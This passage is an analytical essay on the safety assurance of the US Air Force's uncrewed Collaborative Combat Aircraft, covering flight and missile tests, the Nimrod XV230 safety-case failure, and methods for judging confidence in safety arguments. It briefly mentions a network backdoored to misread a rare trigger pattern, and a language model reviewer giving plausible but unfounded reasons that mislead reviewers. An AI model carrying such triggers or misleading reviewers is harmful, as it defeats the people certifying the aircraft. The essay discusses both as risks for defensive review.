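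Having two aircraft types helped the programme. Anduril's YFQ-44A, which the pause did not cover, kept flying, and airmen from the Experimental Operations Unit practised operating it in early April. A mixed fleet can keep some jets flying when a fault grounds the others. It doesn't make either type safer, and if both types carried the same AI pilot, a fault in it could ground them all.

### Production, formation flights and missiles

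The Air Force awarded production contracts to both companies on 17 June 2026, less than four weeks after General Atomics announced the return to flight. It expects to buy more than 150 aircraft by the end of the decade, according to Military Times' *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril* (2026). It also chose six companies that may supply mission autonomy over the next six years. Three of them, Anduril, Collins and Shield AI, started work first, and the Air Force plans to name a main supplier by summer 2027. The jets are therefore going into production before the Air Force has chosen the autonomy software that will fly most of them, which makes sense only if the aircraft's safety does not depend on that choice.

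In October, an F-22 pilot sent broad tactical instructions to a YFQ-44A in flight, and the drone's onboard software chose and flew the manoeuvres, ExecutiveGov reports. A pilot who is flying another fighter and giving the drone only general commands can change its task, but is unlikely to notice and correct a bad turn within a few seconds. The F-22 pilot therefore does not replace the safety pilot aboard the X-62A.

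Shield AI then announced that Hivemind had flown several CCAs in formation and carried out long-range air combat tactics with them, according to Defense Daily's *Hivemind Enabled Drone Teaming for USAF CCA Last Month, Shield AI Says*. This may be the most significant of the recent flights for the safety argument, because the mission software was apparently deciding how close the jets flew to one another. Running identical software in every jet adds a shared weakness, because an error that makes one jet turn the wrong way may make its neighbour do the same, or leave the neighbour's software predicting a turn that never happens. A collision between uncrewed jets costs money, but a collision with an F-22 could kill its pilot, and the safety evidence for one kind of formation does not carry over to the other.

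The weapons tests followed a more traditional course. In February, the Air Force began flying the aircraft with inert missiles to check handling, structural strength and airworthiness, according to DVIDS's *Collaborative Combat Aircraft program progresses through deliberate weapons integration testing* (2026). In July, a YFQ-44A fired an AIM-120 air-to-air missile at a digital target over the Mojave Desert. In its announcement, carried in EIN Presswire's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, the Air Force stresses that only a human operator may decide to release a weapon. That rule limits who can start an attack but does not address the flight hazards of a launch, such as the missile striking the aircraft as it leaves.

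A YFQ-42 fired the same type of missile from its internal bay in November, according to Airforce Technology's *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay*. A launch immediately changes a jet's weight and often its centre of gravity, the two quantities behind the April crash. The November flight is therefore modest evidence that the corrected autopilot can handle such a change. But it covers only one launch, and a production jet will fly with many combinations of fuel and weapons, including uneven loads left when a missile fails to release.

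No airworthiness approval for either aircraft appears to be public. When the YFQ-42A first flew, the Air Force described a sequence of tests by the manufacturer, independent evaluations at Edwards and operational assessments at Nellis Air Force Base (Aerotech News, *Collaborative Combat Aircraft, YFQ-42A takes to the air for flight testing*, 2025). Some authority must have cleared the aircraft for these flights, and General Atomics' statement implies that one did so again after the crash. Clearance for test flights over the desert can rest on keeping people out of the way, but routine flights beside crewed fighters and near towns need a stronger safety case.

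Any permanent approval will have to specify whether it covers an aircraft with one version of the AI pilot or with any version that complies with A-GRA. With two aircraft types, six vendors and monthly updates, approving each combination separately could mean 144 decisions a year, which gives the Air Force a reason to prefer a single approval for each aircraft type. To justify a single approval, the aircraft makers would have to show that their flight software can keep the jet away from people and other aircraft by itself, whatever the AI pilot does. Both types are due to join the Emerald Flag exercise in December 2026, which is meant to show how they operate alongside the Air Force's existing aircraft.

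## How a safety case can mislead, and how confidence in it is judged

Whoever approves the Collaborative Combat Aircraft for regular service will have to judge a safety argument that relies heavily on evidence from the aircraft's makers. British officials made a similar judgement about the Nimrod, a crewed reconnaissance aircraft, and were badly wrong.

On 2 September 2006, RAF Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in flight and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had probably overflowed during refuelling and ignited on a hot air pipe. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave investigated the loss for the government in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). In its executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, he traced the danger to design changes in about 1969, 1979 and 1989. He concluded that a competent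 safety case would have prevented the accident.

The aircraft did have a safety case. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, did the first two phases, the ministry's project team did the third, and the defence company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. The fatal hazard was even on the list, as Hazard H73. It got past every safeguard:

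| Safeguard | What the Review found |
|---|---|
| BAE Systems' hazard analysis | Engineers listed the fire hazard but did not properly assess it |
| Handover meetings in 2004 | BAE Systems did not disclose how many hazards it had left unresolved |
| The ministry's project team | Staff did not read the reports carefully, and later graded H73 "Tolerable" |
| QinetiQ | It signed off the work without having read any of BAE Systems' reports |

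BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", and H73 was both. According to Army Technology, the project team's leader later said that the explosion had been graded "improbable" and should have been graded higher, which would have prompted further action. The American risk matrix has the same weakness, because regrading a catastrophic hazard from Remote to Improbable lets the programme manager accept it on their own authority.

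Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017), he lists a dozen faults in military safety cases generally. For example, consultants wrote cases for aircraft they had never examined, and auditors checked the process instead of the substance. Few people at the Nimrod's home base knew the aircraft had a safety case. He also warns that Goal Structuring Notation diagrams can be yards long and that their complexity gives false comfort.

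According to UK MAA (2014), the government accepted 80 of Haddon-Cave's 84 recommendations, and the Military Aviation Authority was established on 1 April 2010. The duty holders who now sign for British military aircraft also date from these reforms, which Haddon-Cave welcomed in a December 2009 statement, *Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009). The government refused to rename safety cases "Risk Cases", a change Haddon-Cave had wanted in order to remind authors that their job was to manage risk, not to assume safety. The new name would not have corrected QinetiQ's failure to read the reports, but the proposal addressed a real problem with how people write safety cases.

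### Leveson's objection

Nancy Leveson, who developed the hazard analysis method STPA, thinks the problem lies in the safety case itself. In *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, she writes that people can always find a way to argue that a system is safe, whether it is or not. If their goal is to prove safety, they will look for evidence of it and interpret what they find in its favour, which psychologists call confirmation bias. She would stop using an argument for safety as the basis for certification.

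She also says that the Nimrod investigation found the use of safety cases primarily responsible for the accident. This overstates Haddon-Cave's findings. He blamed design flaws, cuts, poor maintenance arrangements and managers he named, as well as the safety case, and in 2017 he called safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly. The fire risk predated the Nimrod safety case by decades, so abolishing the case would not have removed it. But the Nimrod does support her point about bias, because people who had a long list of unresolved hazards in front of them still concluded that the aircraft was safe.

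In *NYTimes*, a discussion on a safety engineers' mailing list, Leveson (2014) argued that a required process avoids the bias because developers do not choose which information to give the regulator. Peter Ladkin (2014) replied by asking why the engineers who check civil aircraft designs for the regulator wouldn't be just as prone to it. His objection seems right, because a rule can require a hazard analysis, but someone still has to decide whether a hazard is credible and whether a strange test result matters. Regulators also have no agreed list of activities that would make a flight-critical neural network safe.

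*The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011) defines a safety case narrowly, as an argument for why a system is safe. Leveson's objection therefore has less force when engineers must also argue that the system might be unsafe. Her argument is stronger when she recommends starting with the ways a system could cause harm. She reports that a System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) of an American missile defence system found so many ways a missile could be launched by accident that deployment and testing stopped for six months. Engineers can include the results of such an analysis in a safety case, provided they do the analysis before settling on the conclusion.

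### Do safety cases make aircraft safer?

Leveson says there is almost no evidence that safety cases are effective. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins defend the method and work at the University of York, where much of it originated, but they concede in *Safety Cases* that the evidence is poor. They consider accounts of successful projects little more than detailed anecdotes. The main study of whether safety cases work relied on interviews and earlier literature. Controlled comparisons are rare because few managers would pay for two safety programmes on the same aircraft.

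Habli and colleagues reply that most other safety methods lack such evidence too, and that it is more useful to compare safety cases with other ways of spending the same effort. For the Nimrod, one could ask whether £400,000 would have saved more lives if the ministry had spent it on engineers to inspect the fuel and hot-air pipes. They also want researchers to study how a safety case changes what people do. Researchers could record, for instance, how often writing the argument led engineers to change the design. If it almost never did, the case probably had little practical effect, even if it looked good.

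Habli and colleagues reject some criticisms, such as the claim that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development, but they take confirmation bias seriously. In *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (2015), Chris Hobbs cites research suggesting that it may be impossible to write a safety case free of this bias. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) also reports common complaints that safety case authors have little guidance on what makes an argument effective and that the method depends on a good regulatory culture.

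The usual defence against bias is an independent reviewer, which the Nimrod safety case nominally had. Haddon-Cave cites a warning by Tim Kelly of York that projects often have people who can write a safety case but nobody with the skill to challenge it. Another defence is to require authors to record their own doubts. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) notes that Leveson's criticisms echo Haddon-Cave's, so critics and defenders of safety cases largely agree on what goes wrong but disagree about whether better arguments can fix it.

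### Putting a number on confidence

A reviewer weighing hundreds of claims might welcome a single number for confidence in the top-level claim, and researchers have proposed many ways to calculate one. Typically, an analyst scores each item of evidence, and a formula combines the scores step by step up the tree of claims. The result differs from a statistical bound on a failure rate because most of the scores are opinions.

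Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined 12 such techniques for NASA. They tried to reproduce each technique's published example, then changed the inputs to see whether the answer still made sense. Nine techniques gave implausible results. The other three could not be tested this way because their publications had no usable example.

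In one example, the argument is that a system is safe because engineers have eliminated hazards A and B. Graydon and Holloway changed only the confidence that the list of hazards was complete.

| Confidence that the hazard list is complete | Calculated confidence that the system is safe |
|---|---|
| 99.9% | 90.0% |
| 85% (the published example) | 89.5% |
| 0.1% | 86.4% |

A reviewer who has almost no faith in the hazard list should not be 86% sure that the system is safe. The three results lie on a straight line:

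$$C = 0.864 + 0.036\,x$$

where x is the confidence in the hazard list and C the confidence in safety. The technique therefore treats a system as 86.4% likely to be safe even if its engineers have certainly missed a hazard. This might be true of a design with a long safe record, but nothing in the argument supports it, and the people who thought the Nimrod was "safe anyway" had made the same assumption.

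With another technique, good evidence about most hazards could hide bad evidence about one. In an argument about 21 hazards, Graydon and Holloway replaced the evidence about one hazard with evidence that was almost worthless, and the score for the top claim fell only from 0.80 to 0.77. When they merged 19 of the other hazards into one, without changing the system or what was known about it, the score fell to 0.08. A programme could therefore raise its score by dividing its hazards more finely, and weak evidence about a fatal hazard such as H73 would barely lower it.

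The evidence for techniques for judging confidence in a safety case is weak. In one experiment, 31 master's students judged short arguments, and a technique's results differed from their judgements by about one step on a five-step scale. But the researchers had used the students' answers to set up the technique. In a survey about another technique, 13 of 21 safety experts agreed that it would make assessments more accurate, but the survey measured only their opinions.

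Graydon and Holloway conclude that nobody should rely on techniques for quantifying confidence in safety arguments to approve a critical system without much better evidence. They suggest checking whether different analysts get similar numbers for the same argument, and whether systems with high scores have fewer accidents. The second check would be difficult because accidents are rare and safety arguments are usually confidential.

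### Assurance 2.0

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, give numbers a smaller role. They aim for "indefeasible" confidence, which means that no credible new information would overturn the conclusion. To reach it, reviewers assess a case in four ways:

- **Soundness.** Each step has to follow logically, and the evidence has to make its premises credible.
- **Probability.** Reviewers may calculate a figure, but only for a case that is already sound. It is mainly useful for less critical systems and for judging how much a remaining doubt matters.
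- **Challenge.** Authors and reviewers search for defeaters and record each one with its answer.
- **Residual risk.** If they cannot fully answer a defeater, they have to show that the risk it leaves is negligible.

Under these rules, an argument must be sound before anyone calculates a probability of safety. An argument with an untrustworthy hazard list is unsound, so nobody would calculate that the system was 86% likely to be safe.

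The method also changes how engineers choose evidence. For each item, they compare how likely it would be if the claim C were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false:

$$\frac{P(E \mid C)}{P(E \mid \text{not } C)}$$

Suppose a guard passes a routine test flight 99% of the time if it works and 90% of the time if it has a serious flaw. A pass is then only 1.1 times as likely from a working guard as from a flawed one, so it is weak evidence that the guard works. If a working guard would also pass a much harsher test 99% of the time, but a flawed one only 5% of the time, the ratio is about 20. An author who collects only favourable results can fill a safety case with passes from routine tests without noticing how weak that evidence is.

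*Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) presents defeaters as a defence against confirmation bias. A team can also write a countercase, a full argument that the system is unsafe. For the Nimrod, the list of open hazards would have been an obvious place to start. Assurance 2.0 still depends on people who look hard for defeaters, and its popularity among researchers does not show that it prevents accidents. Habli and colleagues' objection to older safety cases also applies to Assurance 2.0.

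### "The backup manoeuvre is always available"

Suppose an uncrewed jet's guard relies on a 4 g pull-up, and its safety case claims that this manoeuvre is always available. The Guardrails flights on the X-62A suggest a defeater, because the jet lost speed rapidly in some tests and the software did not control speed. The greatest load factor a wing can produce is roughly

$$n_{\max} = \left(\frac{V}{V_s}\right)^2$$

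where V is the airspeed and V_s the stall speed in level flight. If V_s is 130 knots, the jet needs 260 knots to pull 4 g. At 200 knots it can pull only 2.4 g.

The designers might respond by having the guard keep the jet above 280 knots. A reviewer could then point out that a jet 25% heavier than the one in their calculation stalls at 145 knots and needs 291 knots to pull 4 g. The designers then raise the limit to 300 knots, based on the heaviest permitted weight, and narrow the claim to "The 4 g pull-up is available whenever the guard is engaged and the jet is within its permitted weight and above 300 knots." The claim no longer includes the word "always", and the case needs a separate argument for take-off and landing, when the jet has to fly more slowly.

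A doubt remains about the airspeed itself. Ice could block all the jet's airspeed probes at once and make it seem faster than it is. If that happens once in 100,000 hours, and the jet is close enough to the limit for it to matter 1% of the time, the backup would be unavailable without warning at a rate of

$$10^{-5} \times 10^{-2} = 10^{-7} \text{ per flying hour}$$

The British benchmark for a failure condition that could destroy a combat aircraft is ten times stricter. The estimate may also be too low, because ice adds drag, which makes slow flight more likely just when the probes fail. This doubt is therefore not negligible. The designers could keep the jet out of icing conditions or add a speed estimate that does not depend on the probes, and the reviewer would then look for defeaters to whichever fix they chose.

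### Cases that change in service

An argument that was sound when approved can become wrong as the aircraft, its software or its surroundings change. Haddon-Cave complained that safety cases sat on shelves once finished. In 2020, Erfan Asaadi, Ewen Denney, Ganesh Pai and colleagues proposed dynamic assurance cases, which use operational data to update confidence in a claim.

One example is an aircraft that taxis by itself and uses a neural network and camera images to estimate its distance from the centreline. Before the system enters service, engineers write the safety argument and decide what to monitor. During taxiing, a statistical model uses recent measurements to estimate the probability that the aircraft will stay close enough to the centreline. If the estimate is low, the aircraft can slow down or stop.

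Denney and Pai had also helped to develop one of the techniques that failed Graydon and Holloway's tests. The taxiing estimate is easier to defend, because engineers can check it against what happens. If the model gives a probability of 95% on many occasions, the aircraft should stay within its limits on about 95% of them. To check this, engineers need an accurate position from a source other than the camera, since images that cause errors in the network could also cause errors in the model.

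Data collected over months can also undermine the original argument, and combining them with earlier data can hide the problem. Suppose the network made 2 large errors in 4,000 test runs, or 1 in 2,000, and the safety case allows 1 in 500. At a new airfield it then makes 5 large errors in 500 runs. The combined record is 7 errors in 4,500 runs, or about 1 in 640, so the system still appears to meet its limit. But if the error rate were still 1 in 2,000, the chance of at least 5 errors in 500 runs would be about 1 in 150,000. Something about the new airfield is different, and the observed rate there is 1 in 100, five times the limit. The people who maintain a dynamic case should test whether new data fit the old before combining them.

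The right response depends on what has changed. These are reasonable rules for the taxiing aircraft:

| Event | Immediate response | Work before normal use resumes |
|---|---|---|
| The estimated probability falls during a taxi | Slow down or stop | Find out whether the surroundings, a sensor or the network caused it |
| Engineers retrain the network | Stop counting the old version's results as direct evidence | Repeat the independent tests and review every claim that relies on the network |
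| Engineers replace the camera | Suspend the claims that depend on its images | Test the network with the new camera |
| The aircraft meets something the case assumed it never would, such as a runway without markings | Withdraw the clearance for those conditions | Add the hazard and look for others that rest on the same assumption |

It would be sensible to let software tighten the limits automatically but require a named person to loosen them. Otherwise, a long quiet period could raise confidence until the aircraft had permission to do things nobody had reviewed. Stopping is a safe response only on the ground, so a dynamic case for a jet in flight would still depend on claims like the one about the pull-up.

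A safety case may not cover some updates at all. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that outside companies can update their AI models without the system owner's control, so the owner cannot freeze the approved version. A military programme should not accept that arrangement for flight-critical software.

### Language models as authors and reviewers

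Updating a large argument by hand is slow, so automation is attractive. NCC Group (2024) describes a research tool, the Synthesis Assistant, that drafts assurance cases with the help of a language model. The user supplies the top claim, a description of the system, possible defeaters and the available evidence. The tool then assembles an argument in formal logic and produces a diagram and a written summary. Lee and colleagues propose a wider set of tools, including a builder that updates the case after each round of tests and a validator for government bodies or accredited outsiders.

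Once an argument is in formal logic, an ordinary program can check whether its conclusion follows from its premises, but not whether the premises are true. Such a check would not have caught the false beliefs about the aircraft that caused the Nimrod safety case to fail. A language model might detect that a test report covers the wrong software version, but it could also generate a plausible but unfounded reason why the difference doesn't matter.

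No error rate appears to be public for a language model that writes or reviews the safety case of a military aircraft. Engineers could measure one by planting flaws in copies of old cases. Suppose a case has 210 steps, of which 10 are flawed, and the model flags 80% of the flawed steps and 5% of the sound ones. It would raise 18 flags, of which 8 were correct, and miss 2 flaws. That would help a reviewer who still read the whole case but mislead one who read only the flagged steps. The Nimrod case would be a poor test, because most models have probably learned from the many published accounts of its flaws.

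Automation could also remove some of the benefit of writing a case, since Habli and colleagues suggest that the manual work may help engineers understand their system better. If a model writes the argument, engineers could end up approving a document that none of them has thought through, as the Nimrod team did with BAE Systems' reports. Language models therefore seem more useful as critics than as authors. If a critic raises a false alarm, a reviewer loses some time, but a convincing false argument may lead to the loss of an aircraft. The critic should preferably be a different model from any that helped with the draft, since a model may overlook its own mistakes.

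### Reviewing evidence that outsiders may not see

QinetiQ's staff failed to read the evidence about the Nimrod. Reviewers of an autonomous combat aircraft may not be allowed to see the evidence about that aircraft, because governments classify data about enemy weapons and often the results of tests against them, and vendors usually treat their training data and network weights as trade secrets.

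Haddon-Cave recommended that the armed services or the regulator write safety cases, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. This would have suited the Nimrod, whose ground crews knew about its leaks and repairs. With a neural network, the vendor holds much of the relevant knowledge. A government team can still be responsible for the argument, but it needs a contractual right to inspect the vendor's evidence. It should write that right into the contract terms before choosing a vendor, while its bargaining position is still strong.

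Government engineers with security clearances are probably the best reviewers for the Collaborative Combat Aircraft, because they can examine both the aircraft maker's flight software and a competitor's AI pilot. Neither company is likely to show the other everything. But these engineers work for the government that wants the aircraft in service, and the Pentagon's operational testing office has lost about half its civilian staff. A contractor may have more expertise, though it may want more work from the same customer. University researchers often have less at stake, but few have clearances.

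Reviewers can test some claims without seeing everything behind them. If a vendor will not reveal its network's weights, reviewers can still run the network on images the vendor has never seen and measure how often it fails in the conditions those images show. This test would not reveal a hidden trigger, such as a rare pattern that someone had trained the network to misread, so reviewers need access to the vendor's records and staff to check a claim that nobody has tampered with the network.

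Reviewers can divide the work in a similar way when evidence is classified. A cleared specialist could confirm that the jamming tests cover every enemy jammer on a secret list, and the other reviewers could rely on that statement without seeing the list. The case should record who confirmed it and which version of the list they used, so that the claim is reviewed again when a jammer is added. If nobody with the right clearance and expertise is sufficiently independent, the approving official should treat the claim as unsupported and approve the aircraft only for flights where jamming is not expected.
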